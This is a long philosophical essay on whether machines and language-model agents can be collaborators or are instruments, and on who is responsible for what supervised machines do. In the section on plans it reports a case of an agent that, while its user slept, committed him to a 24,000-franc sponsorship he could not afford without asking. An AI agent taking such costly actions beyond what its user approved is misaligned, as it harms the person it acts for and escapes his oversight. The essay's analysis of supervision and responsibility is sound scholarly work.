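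Bratman's walkers are equals, whereas people usually give machines orders. Scott Shapiro extends Bratman's account to groups with a boss. For example, a head chef and her assistant may share an intention to cook dinner. She intends him to adopt her orders as part of his own plan, he intends to adopt them, and both know this. Only the assistant has to adjust his plans, while equals would adjust to each other.

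A machine could easily meet the part about orders. But it would also have to intend that it and the chef cook dinner, and a machine that only aims to chop the onions doesn't intend that. Köhler uses this point against the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who claims that supervised machines collaborate with their supervisors.

*Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill 2025) sorts accounts of such intentions by who has them. A shared intention might be one mental state that belongs to two people, as siblings share a parent. It might belong to an aggregate of the two people, or it might reduce to their individual intentions, as Bratman thinks. Butterfill suggests that philosophers may have to combine these strategies instead of looking for a single correct account. If so, a machine could meet all of Bratman's conditions and still lack something that human partners have.

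### Schmidt and Loidolt's four kinds of interaction

Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, also think each rival account captures part of what people do together. They interviewed engineers and other researchers in Darmstadt about machine partners. Autonomy, joint action, trust and the making of new meaning kept coming up, and they use these topics to distinguish four kinds of interaction.

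| Kind | Do the two share a goal? | Do people foresee everything the machine may do? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Wholly or partly | A virus scanner that pauses when its user needs the computer's memory |
| Collaboration | Yes, one the person sets | Yes | A care robot with programmed tasks |
| Cooperation | Yes, one the person sets | No | A rover that learns its way around an unknown planet |
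| Social partnership | Yes, and each has a genuine interest in it | Not what defines it | Two people |

They call the machine a partner in a trivial sense in coordination, and in a weak sense in collaboration and cooperation. Only social partnership is partnership in the strong sense.

Autonomy alone doesn't make something a partner, since badgers, snails and business rivals are autonomous too. Schmidt and Loidolt argue that a social partner must be something people can treat as an "end in itself", Kant's phrase for someone who is never merely a means to other people's purposes. They think this depends on what the partner is, so a user can't make a machine an end in itself by becoming fond of it. They reject Coeckelbergh's claim that the relation depends only on how the robot appears to people.

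Schmidt and Loidolt observe that robotics researchers nearly always adopt an account of joint action like Bratman's, and suspect this is because it can be modelled as information processing. They think the other accounts require consciousness. The most demanding one they discuss, by Thomas Szanto, requires partners to experience each other's consciousness directly, as when someone sees anger in a flushed face. A robot that works out from the air temperature and a woman's facial movements that she is hot and thirsty doesn't meet this requirement. Schmidt and Loidolt think machines are capable of only a thin kind of joint action, in which the machine pursues a common goal with a person and takes account of what the person is doing.

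Their argument for requiring consciousness is not conclusive. They ask how a we-intention could differ from an ordinary one except in how it feels to have it. A functionalist would reply that it differs in what it leads people to do, such as helping a partner who is struggling with her part. They know of no worked-out description of we-intentions in terms of information, but that doesn't show that one is impossible.

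People trust a friend to keep an agreement when something more attractive comes up, but they rely on a hammer's head to stay on. Schmidt and Loidolt would like engineers to talk about a machine's "reliability", which they can measure, and to reserve "trust" for agents with intentions and goodwill. Designers often give robots human features so that people will trust them, which encourages people to expect goodwill that the robots don't have. But there may be no agreed way to measure the reliability of machines whose behaviour nobody can fully anticipate.

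Schmidt and Loidolt finally discuss how two agents can produce a meaning that neither had planned. For example, a child offers her father a toy, he hesitates, she snatches it back, and a game of teasing begins. For machines, they imagine a solar-powered rover called Co-OP on an unknown planet. It keeps taking winding routes through the shade, and when scientists try to steer it into the sun, it warns them that the sunny route is worse. They let it continue. Months later, they discover unknown energy fields on the sunlit ground that would have drained it. Schmidt and Loidolt call the rover's part in this discovery "blind" because only the scientists understand what the discovery means.

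An invented rover can't show what real machines do. Unexpected discoveries also don't require a partner, since a telescope can lead astronomers to things they never imagined. The rover seems most like a partner when it warns the scientists, because it then responds to their plan with information they need. But Schmidt and Loidolt distinguish collaboration from cooperation by what people foresaw. They count a face-recognition program as an example of cooperation because nobody understands the features it has learned, although it presumably takes no account of its user.

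They conclude that no current machine is a social partner and that the technology for one is "not yet within sight", though they don't rule it out for the future. Their final standard is hard to reconcile with their starting point. They first allow that people partner with children and with working animals on farms, but later restrict social partnership to conscious agents with human-like qualities, which seems to exclude working animals such as sheepdogs. They also deny that machines can have joint commitments, but later describe such commitments as necessary for collaboration with machines.

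### Strasser's case for something in between

In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby (2023) think that some interactions with machines are more than tool use, even though the machines fall far short of human partners. They first argue against theories of action that would exclude machines from the start.

Donald Davidson thought that nobody can have a single isolated intention. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, a person has to believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and many other things that fit together. On this view, agency is all or nothing. Strasser and Wilby object that small children and some animals seem to take part in joint actions without such a system of beliefs, and that children acquire the full system gradually. They also reply to Searle that biology may be just one way to realise agency.

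They then propose a minimal kind of joint action with different conditions for each side, so the person may be a full moral agent while the machine has only minimal agency. They leave the detailed conditions to Strasser's earlier papers. In a passage that Schmidt and Loidolt quote, Strasser counts artificial agents as social partners if they use social abilities to contribute to a "reciprocal exchange of social information".

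Strasser and Wilby's "AI-stance" adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the design stance expects an alarm clock to ring because its makers designed it to. Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts a chess player's moves from her beliefs and her desire to win. Strasser and Wilby think the intentional stance credits machines with too much and the design stance with too little. Someone who takes the AI-stance treats the machine as unable to evaluate or reconsider ends but fully rational about means, and perhaps so expert about means that they defer to it completely on them.

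Strasser and Wilby acknowledge that this causes a difficulty. On Bratman's view, two cooks aren't making a sauce together if one is doing it at gunpoint, because both have to intend the end. Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing machine can intend an end. So what they call minimal joint action would not count as joint action for Bratman, and they need to explain why their looser use of the term is better. Their best reason is the case of small children, which suggests that the usual conditions are too strict. But a child who helps to build a tower normally wants the tower, so the comparison doesn't support dropping the requirement that both partners want the result.

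The claim that machines don't address ends also fits current language models less well than the systems Strasser and Wilby were considering. A model can generate a reply pointing out that a traveller's wish to save money conflicts with her wish to arrive rested, and asking which matters more. The reply might reflect real evaluation or only resemble it, but either way it addresses her ends. Strasser (2024) has since extended her argument to language models, which she describes as neither persons nor things.

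Strasser and Wilby agree with Schmidt and Loidolt about much of what machines can do, and both pairs place machines somewhere between a hammer and a colleague. Part of their disagreement is over the word "tool". They differ in substance over whether real partnership requires consciousness. Schmidt and Loidolt say it does, while Strasser and Wilby see no reason to require a human partner's biological make-up or inner life.

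### Machine teammates in engineering

Engineers were discussing machine partners long before this debate. In 1960, J.C.R. Licklider wrote about "man-computer symbiosis", taking the word from biology, where it describes different organisms that live in close association without merging. Tong explains that computers at the time could only solve problems that people had already formulated. Licklider wanted them to help people formulate the problems too.

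In Licklider's vision, people would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer would do the routine work needed to prepare for decisions. Tong calls this a co-equal partnership, but only the people choose its goals. The computer is rather like the machine in Strasser and Wilby's account, which contributes only the means.

In 1962, Douglas Engelbart proposed to improve people's thinking by developing their language, equipment, methods and training as one system. He and his team demonstrated the computer mouse and on-screen text editing in 1968. Tong traces the present dispute over whether machines are tools or teammates to the difference between Engelbart's plan and Licklider's.

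In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and four colleagues set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They argued that people who work together enter a "basic compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue the common goal and to prevent their coordination from breaking down. Team members must also be able to predict and redirect each other, and to maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. By this standard, an autopilot is a poor team player if it silently compensates for a growing fault and then hands over control when it no longer can.

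A machine could be predictable and easy to redirect without intending anything. The compact is more demanding and resembles Gilbert's joint commitment. Engineers can program a machine to warn its operator before it reaches its limits, but it would then only be behaving as if it had agreed to something. That behaviour may be all that matters for safety in the cockpit.

Later researchers gave more attention to "shared mental models", the overlap in what team members understand about the task, the equipment, each other's skills and who does what. In robotics, a machine may build one model of itself and another of its human partner's intentions and knowledge. This is useful, but an overlap is less than common knowledge. A surgeon and a robot could both have an accurate model of an operation while the surgeon has no idea what the robot's model is.

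Some engineers use "joint action" in a much less demanding sense. *From Proposal to Execution* (2026), which models how people and machines share control, uses the term for any pair of actions, one from each agent. If *A*ᵢ and *A*ⱼ are the sets of actions open to the two agents, the joint actions are all the pairs in *A*ᵢ × *A*ⱼ. One such pair is a car suggesting a turn and its driver accepting. A function assigns each pair an outcome in a given context, or marks the pair as invalid. If the driver isn't paying attention, the same suggestion may trigger a fallback instead.

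Defining joint action as a pair of actions, one by the person and one by the machine, helps engineers check that a system has a defined response to every combination. Strangers who walk side by side also produce pairs of actions without sharing an intention, so an engineer who reports "joint action" in this sense isn't disagreeing with a philosopher who says the machine shares no intention.

Researchers still dispute the idea of machines as teammates, and Shneiderman is its best-known critic. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, proposes a compromise in which AI is both a tool and a possible collaborator, while people lead and keep final authority. This resembles Shapiro's group with a boss, except that Xu doesn't require the machine to share an intention with the person in charge. Xu also describes the new relationship as one of shared trust and mutual awareness,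 but concedes that AI can't yet provide all its features.

### Testing a language-model agent

Suppose the physician asks a language-model agent to help her organise a training day for the clinic's staff. The agent can use her email and calendar, and it works through a series of steps until it judges the task finished. It proposes a plan, asks whether she would rather close the clinic for a day or use two evenings, and rewrites the plan when she says the nurses can't stay late. This looks a lot like two people organising something together.

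Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, thinks that such agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. He uses a longer version of Bratman's conditions, which also requires the partners to respond to each other and stay committed. He argues that agents imitate several of these features but don't form we-intentions or take part in real common knowledge. For this denial he cites only a 2004 paper by Floridi and Sanders, which can't be evidence about agents built two decades later. It is therefore better to check each condition separately.

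#### Does the agent intend that they do it?

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarizes Bratman's account of intentions, which describes them by their function. Someone with an intention has to work out how to achieve it and keeps track of whether her attempts succeed, but she needn't intend every side effect she expects. The physician's agent has functional counterparts to at least the first two of these. It breaks the task into steps, and it tries another caterer when one doesn't reply.

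The written plan is weak evidence on its own, because a model could write a plausible plan that has no influence on what it does next. Experiments on a model's internal activity are more informative. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar et al. (2026) had models write rhyming lines and altered their internal activity at the end of the line before the rhyming one. This changed both the rhyme word and the words leading up to it. The effect appeared even in models with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

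In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether language models have states that resemble intentions and not just beliefs. He considers, among other features, whether a state directs what the model does. The state that Maar and colleagues altered seems to do this, since changing it changed the output. But choosing a rhyme one line ahead falls far short of sticking to a project for three weeks. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly treat a model's representations and its dispositions to act as separate questions. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, but a system could represent the world without intending to do anything in it.

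Bratman also requires an intention that *they* organise the day. The agent's goal might only be that the training day takes place, or that the physician's request is complete. One way to tell would be to see what the agent does if she stops answering. It should treat her absence as a problem for the project if it intended to organise the day with her, but would carry on alone, if it could, if it only wanted the result. The word "we" in its messages doesn't show which it intends, because models learn from people's messages to colleagues, which often use the word.

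Successful coordination doesn't establish that agents are acting together either. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), researchers gave agents a place to store notes, described as for their own convenience, and never told them that other agents existed. To succeed at the joint task, an agent had to use another agent's intermediate result. When a list showed an agent an entry that another had written, the agent then read another agent's entry in 213 of 215 runs, and in 280 of 286 runs in a second version of the experiment. The researchers note that their measure doesn't establish that the agents intended to coordinate. Each was pursuing its own task, like people who run to the same shelter in the rain.

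#### Do the plans fit together for the right reason?

The agent does better at adjusting its plan. When the physician rules out evenings, it drops them, and it would presumably also drop a venue she couldn't reach. This is a functional counterpart to plans that mesh, at least for whatever she tells it.

But many of the limits on her plan are too obvious to state. Yao describes a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and in the end he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. For Yao, the most important question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan that Heyneman and the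 agent shared or a route that the agent chose without presenting it to him.

A human assistant could make the same mistake, but she would usually recognise that such a large expense might not fit her employer's plans, and ask. The agent had time to ask, since the businessman could have waited until morning. Its plan served Heyneman's stated goal but took no account of what he could afford.

Bratman's second condition also requires each partner to act *because of* the other's intention, so it isn't enough for the agent to have information about what the physician intends. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) reports that models represent what a person was trying to do more reliably than they act on it. For example, a person shares a finished project, and the model criticises the code. Similarly, if the physician sends the agent her finished programme for the day because she is pleased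 with it, the agent may start to reorganise the afternoon. In such a case the model has information about her intention but doesn't act on it.

#### Is any of this common knowledge?

The physician and the agent can both consult a written record of their conversation, so if she writes "as we agreed on Monday", the agent can find the passage. The record serves the function of common ground well, and in one way it is better than human memory, because neither has to rely on memory for what the other wrote.

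But the record contains only what each of them wrote. She can see that the agent proposed to book the hall first, but not whether that proposal will still guide what it does if the hall turns out to be expensive. The record may also grow too long for the agent to use all of it, or disappear from its working memory when a new session starts. She might then rely on an agreement that no longer influences the agent.

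People can only know what is true. If the agent doesn't intend that it and the person organise the day together, they can't have common knowledge that it does, however openly they talk. The agent has the means to share knowledge, but it can meet Bratman's third condition (common knowledge) only if it also meets the first (intending the joint activity).

Judgements about that condition depend partly on philosophy. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the dispute over whether models have human-like capacities or merely match patterns to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. A functionalist can regard the agent's planning as a limited sort of intention and look for better evidence that its goal includes the physician. Searle would see only an appearance of intention, whatever the evidence.

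The physician can decide how closely to watch the agent without settling this question. Yao warns that people who mistake the illusion for real cooperation tend to check less. If the agent must show her every payment before committing her to it, she can catch an expense like the one in Davos whether or not the agent intends anything.

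## Is a supervised machine a collaborator or an instrument?

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that an automated car or a military robot collaborates with people because they set its goals and supervise it. He concludes that those people are responsible for what it does.

He begins with two crashes from 2016. In February, one of Google's test cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Nobody was hurt, and Google admitted that it bore some responsibility and promised better software. In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the car died. Tesla expressed sympathy and promised better sensors, but insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

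Many philosophers were then writing about such machines as if they acted on their own. Robert Sparrow, for example, argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone can't remove human responsibility. If someone chooses to run dangerous equipment controlled by a randomising program, she is responsible for the harm it causes even though she couldn't predict it. He thinks a machine puts human responsibility in doubt only if it is an agent that acts independently of people, and that current autonomous cars and weapons are agents but don't act independently.

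### Nyholm's ladder

Nyholm sorts agents by what they can do. He limits each kind of agency to a "domain", because a car that handles traffic well may be able to do nothing else.

| Kind of agency | What the agent does | Automated car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursues a goal in response to its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Also keeps to rules about how to pursue it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
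| Supervised | Also defers to an authority who can stop it or take over | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can act without one |
| Responsible | Understands criticism, and defends or changes its conduct in reply | No | No | Yes |

A footballer shows the first three kinds of agency at once, because she tries to score, she keeps to the rules, and a referee can stop her. Responsible agency changes her relation to other people. If her team-mates criticise her for a rough tackle, she can apologise, or she can defend it with reasons that she thinks they should accept. People who argue like this treat each other as equals, whereas a supervised agent only has to defer.

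Nyholm denies that a car is a responsible agent because it can't discuss the reasons for what it does. That was a safe claim about cars in 2017. But a language model can generate a defence of its choices and change course after criticism, so anyone who wants to classify it with the car must also claim that it doesn't understand the criticism, or can't take responsibility as an adult can.

Nyholm then compares two children. One plays with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her. The other rakes leaves because a parent told her to, and the parent watches to make sure she does it properly. Both are supervised, but Nyholm thinks only the second child is collaborating, since she is serving a goal the parent set. He adds that this is true even if she does most of the work.

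An automated car is like the child with the rake. The traveller decides to go to the grocery store, designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car must drive, and somebody will stop it or take over if it drives badly. Nyholm says the same about a military robot, whose commanders set its goals.

We probably can't tell whether people are doing something together from who started it. A homeowner who hires a roofer sets the goal, watches from the garden and can send him away, but few people would say they mended the roof together. Yet when a child starts a game of catch with her mother, they are playing together.

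### A bank robbery, two cars and two military robots

Nyholm models responsibility on a bank robbery that an adult and a child commit on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. The adult is responsible, because he began and managed the robbery and only he can answer for it.

Nyholm then describes four cases with machines. In one, a person rides in a car on autopilot, supervises the driving and would take over if she had to, so she is responsible. In another, the car's makers monitor its performance and regularly update it to drive as they think it should, so the main responsibility is theirs. In the first military case, officers set a robot's goals and will stop using it if it doesn't achieve them, and Nyholm holds them responsible for what it does. In the second, the robot's designers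 also watch whether the officers are satisfied and adjust the robot to suit them. He thinks the only question there is which of these people is most responsible. There might be a genuine gap in responsibility if a robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere, but real robots are there because engineers built them and officers sent them.

Nyholm models the car cases on the two crashes of 2016, but the Tesla crash fits both. The man in the car was supposed to supervise it, as in the first case, and Tesla monitored and updated it, as in the second. If the first case describes the crash, Tesla's statement was right, but if the second does, Tesla bore much more responsibility than it admitted.

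Nyholm recognises this difficulty in the case of a privately bought car that its maker keeps updating. The owner sets the goal and the company determines how the car pursues it, so the car in a sense collaborates with both. He doesn't try to say which of them is more responsible, but he proposes five questions. The table applies them to a privately owned car and to the physician's booking system, assuming that a receptionist works with the clinic's calendar all day.

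| Nyholm's question | A privately owned car | The booking system |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls it? | The owner on the trip, the company over months | The physician, loosely |
| Who can start it, stop it or take over? | The owner | The physician |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | The company's, for its style of driving | The physician's where she gave instructions, otherwise the supplier's |
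| Who is best placed to observe it? | The owner for one trip, the company for the whole fleet | The receptionist |
| Who understands, at least broadly, how it works? | The company | The supplier |

He would also ask who owns the machine and what role each person has, because people can be responsible for things they don't directly control. The physician, for example, has duties to her patients even if she never looks at the calendar.

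### What if the people aren't working together?

As the table shows, the five questions can have different answers. This is the main point of Roos de Jong's reply to Nyholm, *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019). She agrees that automated cars don't act independently of people, but she describes the owner and car as one collaboration and the programmer and car as another. The owner and the programmer have different goals and perhaps conflicting interests, and they may never have heard of each other. If the car crashes on the way to the grocery store simply because it was in the wrong place at the wrong time, we can't tell from Nyholm's account whether to blame the person who chose the store or the people behind the navigation software.

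A bank robbery doesn't have this problem because only one adult is involved. An army involves many, but it has a chain of command, and De Jong doubts that anyone can impose something similar on the loose networks of firms that make a car's parts and software. She draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who discusses "command responsibility", the rule that a commander answers for what subordinates do. If the law always made a car company's senior managers answer for crashes, people would sometimes think the blame unfair because nobody could have anticipated the crash. If the law made exceptions, people would think some harms received too little blame.

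Danaher calls this shortfall a retribution gap, meaning that people want to punish someone but no one is a fitting target. Nyholm could try to close it by dividing the blame among everyone involved. De Jong replies that the shares would have to add up to the right total, and that someone would still have to work out who is responsible for what.

Some of these points are weaker than she thinks. If six firms wrote parts of a car's software, investigators may never discover whose error caused a crash, but the firm that made the error is still responsible. Blame also isn't a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. Two adults who rob a bank together don't each deserve half of what a lone robber would. And wanting to punish somebody doesn't show that anybody deserves it.

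That wish may not be aimed at the humans. *Intelligence brings responsibility* reports strong evidence from earlier experiments that people judge AI systems as responsible as humans when the systems make traffic decisions alone or alongside a human. It finds that people hold an assistant responsible even when it only draws their attention to something, much as an instrument would. Danaher thought people are generally dissatisfied with blaming things unlike humans. Both could be true if people readily assign a machine some responsibility in a questionnaire but get no satisfaction from blaming it after a death.

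De Jong is right, though, that Nyholm gives no way to combine the answers to his questions. One way would be to treat each answer as identifying a power that somebody had, and then ask who failed to use theirs properly. If the supplier's latest update caused the system to misread urgent letters, the supplier is at fault. If the receptionist saw that an urgent patient's appointment was three months away and said nothing, she is partly at fault. This works when somebody failed, but it gives no clear result when the physician reasonably assumed that the supplier had tested the system on letters like hers and the supplier reasonably assumed that clinics would check the appointment dates.

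*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises a similar worry about software agents. Ordinarily, an agent is one person acting for another, as an estate agent acts for a client. With a software agent there is also "a third person in the room", the developer. Some software agents can also hire people, which makes it even harder to say who is responsible. A courier who delivers a parcel for such an agent may know nothing about the plan he is helping with, and the user may not know that the courier exists.

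### Köhler's objection

Köhler accepts most of Nyholm's premises. He grants that current machines have supervised agency, and he agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in the robbery and in both car cases. He denies only that the machines collaborate with anyone.

His argument depends on the claim that joint action requires a shared intention. When someone rides home on autopilot, the car may intend to drive to a certain address, and the passenger may intend to use the car to get home. Neither has to intend that *they* drive home together for the car to do everything its passenger wants. The car is supervised, but nothing in this case makes the drive a joint action, so supervision isn't enough for collaboration.

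This conclusion needs only one counterexample, and Köhler has one on any account that requires both partners to intend the joint activity. Bratman's account requires this, as does Shapiro's extension of it to groups with a boss. The extension matters because, as Köhler mentions in a note, Nyholm has said elsewhere that he means collaboration within a hierarchy. Shapiro prefers a weaker account, on which the members only have to accept a shared plan, but a car can do its job without accepting one. On Gilbert's and Searle's accounts, today's machines couldn't act jointly.

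The result is less certain on a looser account. Strasser and Wilby's minimal joint action doesn't require the machine to intend the goal, so a supervised car might take part in it if it met their other conditions. Nyholm could adopt a similar account. But because it would require so little of the machine, he would have to show that this "collaboration" affects responsibility in the same way as when an adult and a child rob a bank together.

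His own example of the leaves supports Köhler's argument. The child might see herself as helping to prepare the garden for a party, or she might only want to finish and go inside. She and her parent may share an intention in the first case, but in the second she is just doing as she was told. The parent's supervision could be identical in both cases, so it can't determine whether they share an intention.

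Köhler also makes a stronger claim, that most AI systems in the near future probably won't act jointly with people, because their jobs don't require it. This is persuasive for a car, since engineers have little reason to give it intentions about what it and its passenger do together. It is weaker for language models. They learn from enormous amounts of text written by people who were working together, and they may acquire abilities that nobody set out to build.

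*Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), by Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson, objects to the word "collaboration" for a different reason. They argue that collaborators must be of similar status, or at least behave as if they were, and that respect for human dignity may require a sharp line between real and false peers. The requirement of similar status, like Gilbert's account, seems too strict because it excludes small children. Köhler's objection doesn't depend on that requirement.

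### Police dogs and their handlers

If the machines aren't collaborators, Köhler still has to explain why the people in Nyholm's cases are responsible. He says they are responsible because they are using the machines as instruments. These instruments are minimal agents, but people have long used minimal agents. They ride horses, plough with cattle and search for drugs with dogs, and they already have norms about who is responsible when an animal does harm.

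Some of these norms apply to whoever breeds, trains and sells the animal. A police dog must have enough training for its work, and its handler must be able to control it reasonably well. The trainer has to reduce the dangers, tell the user about those that remain, make sure the user knows how to handle the dog, and check all this before selling it. A trainer who neglects these duties is responsible if something goes wrong.

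Others apply to the handler. She must not set the dog on innocent people, and she must take care that it doesn't hurt bystanders. She must know the risks she is taking, check that the dog's training suits the job, and avoid treating it in ways that make it more dangerous.

Köhler transfers both sets of duties to AI. Designers must train and test a system for its intended use and build in safeguards. Users must take care of bystanders and must not modify the system in ways that increase risk. He thinks these duties should be stricter than those for animals, because designers and users have more control over a machine than over a dog.

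Köhler then considers the objection that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do. If this means that the machine's behaviour is impossible to predict, he replies that people know this when they decide to use it. Deciding to use such a chess program is harmless, but anyone who decides to use such an armed robot is reckless and responsible for the result. If the objection means only that nobody can rule out a harmful result, he replies that the same is true of a well-trained dog. He sees no moral difference between using a dog and using a machine that has no goals if each has a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander.

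Sometimes the risk is small, everyone takes due care, and someone still gets hurt. Köhler calls such a case an accident. No one is responsible, but no one ought to be, so it isn't a responsibility gap.

He explains the bank robbery the same way, saying the adult uses the child as an instrument. The child has her own goals, so the adult has less control over her than a driver has over a car, and her interests matter morally. Neither fact makes the adult less responsible.

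The comparison with animals is least convincing where Köhler says that users have more control over machines than over animals. A trainer who sells a dog normally has no further influence on its behaviour, and the handler gets to know it over years. A software company can change its product overnight, and the user's experience of it may then be out of date. The comparison still holds, but some of the duties that a dog's handler would have belong to the company instead. If it keeps the power to change how the machine behaves, it should also have to tell users what it has changed.

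The number of people affected also matters. A badly trained dog endangers the people near it, but a fault in a booking system may affect every clinic that uses it on the same morning. Designers would therefore need to test their systems more carefully than a trainer tests a dog, even if the risk to any one patient is low.

### What do the two sides disagree about in practice?

Nyholm and Köhler both hold that humans are responsible for what supervised machines do. Köhler remarks that Nyholm's five questions are the ones people would ask if something went wrong with any instrument.

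Something can also be both a collaborator and an instrument. A surgeon uses an anaesthetist's skill for her own purposes while they operate on the patient together. So a machine might one day meet Bratman's conditions while its owner continued to use it. If it were still a minimal agent, it couldn't answer for the result, and people would be responsible, just as the adult is in the bank example. Köhler needs the point about shared intentions to refute Nyholm, but not for his own account of responsibility.

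Nyholm mostly asks who was in charge while the machine was running. Köhler also asks what happened earlier, when somebody trained it, sold it and decided to use it. Applied to the Tesla case, Nyholm's first car example makes the man in the seat responsible because he was supposed to be supervising. On Köhler's account, it would also matter whether Tesla had tested its sensors in strong sunlight and told customers what they might miss. Nyholm can include these facts under roles and understanding, but Köhler's comparison with dog trainers makes them much harder to overlook.

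They also disagree about some verdicts. Nyholm says there should be no question that the humans in these collaborations bear significant responsibility, while Köhler allows that sometimes none of them do. Suppose a carefully tested self-driving car, with an attentive person at the wheel, hits a cyclist who falls into its path. Köhler can call this an accident. Taken literally, Nyholm's statement implies that somebody is significantly responsible. That seems wrong, since people don't hold human drivers significantly responsible in similar circumstances. The cyclist may still be entitled to compensation, and de Jong herself notes that it is easier to decide who will pay than who deserves blame.

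American law uses nearly the same word as Köhler. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the standard summary of the law of agency, which states that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Programs are therefore not agents in the way an estate agent is. The article mentions a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a program becomes more autonomous. It also cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful at that point because it presumes that the AI system itself has some underlying responsibility. His worry counts against calling the machine a legal agent, but not against Nyholm's view, which never assigns the machine any responsibility.

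People can also call a machine a collaborator and keep the decisions for themselves. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, one group of contributors describes language models as closer to collaborators than to tools. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman reply that accountability is a human concept, and that extending it to machines would mean treating them as persons. They want key decisions in science to remain with human scientists, a rule a laboratory could adopt whatever it called the model.

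### Can responsibility belong to the whole network?

Unlike Nyholm and Köhler, Kropp and Renner (2026) argue in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* that responsibility can't be attributed to separate actors, human or digital, because people and machines produce actions jointly. They call this joint capacity "co-agency".

Their example is a boy called Noah, a composite based on observations from therapy research. He learned to wash his hands conscientiously during the COVID-19 pandemic and later developed a compulsion to wash them. His family can join a study of a wristband that measures skin conductance and variations in his heart rate. When his stress rises, the wristband gently signals him to use the techniques he has learned in therapy. His mother hopes for a calmer household, and his father fears that Noah will come to depend on a device that nobody has fully validated.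 The therapists rely on sensor data that they only partly understand.

The example shows that no one in the network knows or controls everything, and that Noah's behaviour is in some ways more automatic than the wristband's, but this doesn't rule out individual responsibility. If the wristband failed to signal because its maker had never tested it on children, the maker would have done something wrong, and so perhaps would a therapist who knew this and didn't tell the parents. Kropp and Renner themselves define accountability as attaching to the agent who must answer for the consequences, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that responsibility can't belong to separate actors.

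Their approach is more useful before anything has gone wrong. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, separates being the author of an action and liable for it from having a duty of care and from owing others a justification. She observes that the AI debate concentrates on authorship and liability, and to some extent on justification. Several people can share a duty of care without dividing up blame. Noah's therapists, his parents and the maker could agree in advance who checks the data, who watches for signs of dependence and who may end the trial. De Jong's strangers need a similar arrangement because, unlike soldiers, they have no chain of command to supply one.

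*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* stays closer to the original exchange. It describes artificial systems as having "delegated agency", which people authorise and constrain for specific purposes, and places responsibility on the people who design the systems and delegate to them. This keeps Nyholm's point that the machine's goals come from people but drops his claim that people collaborate with it.

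### Does an agent that runs overnight count as supervised?

Nyholm limits his account to machines that people can control, at least indirectly, and can update or at least stop. He grants that genuine responsibility gaps may appear if people lose control of a machine, but leaves those cases for others to analyse. He also thinks people must build cars and weapons that stay under this kind of control.

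It is less clear whether the limit includes a software agent that works for six hours while its user sleeps. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* describes agentic systems as operating without immediate human direction but within limits that humans have set. Such limits are valuable, since a spending cap, for instance, would restrict what an agent could agree to overnight. But an agent can be kept within limits without being supervised, just as a fence can keep a dog in a field when nobody is watching it.

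Nyholm's definition requires someone who supervises the agent and can stop it or take over. The sleeping user meets at most the second requirement, since she could stop the agent if she woke up and had a reason to. His examples fit a looser standard, however. The car's makers update it when they dislike how it has been driving, and the officers stop using a robot that has performed badly. In both cases the correction may come only after the harm. If that counts as supervision, the overnight agent is supervised too, but so is any program that its owner might one day delete.

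A more useful standard is whether someone has a realistic chance of noticing and correcting a mistake before it does serious harm. By this standard, the same agent can be supervised in one task and not in another. The physician is supervising the agent if it spends the night drafting a report that she will read before anyone else does, but not if it spends the night sending letters to her patients, because they will have gone out before she can check them. How long the agent works unchecked matters less than how soon a mistake would cause harm. A wrong appointment may sit in the calendar for weeks before it hurts anybody, so a check every few days could be enough for most patients, though not for one who needs to be seen tomorrow.

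A supervisor must have a real chance to catch and correct the machine's errors. Someone who approves six hours of work after glancing at it for five minutes will miss most of them. An off switch may not help either, if stopping the agent halfway through moving patients' files leaves half of them in the wrong place. A second program that halts the agent when it breaks a rule can reduce the danger, but neither program can answer for the outcome, so a person still has to learn of the problem in time to act. Legal requirements for human oversight don't guarantee that chance. *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance* points out that many policies, including the European Union's AI Act, require some form of human involvement without examining their own assumptions about agency.

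By this standard, many agents that run for hours without review are not supervised, at least for the actions that take effect during the run. They aren't independent in Nyholm's sense either, because they pursue a goal that someone gave them. They resemble a child whom a parent has sent to the shop alone. This case falls between Nyholm's two examples, the child at play and the child with the rake, both of whom have a parent watching.

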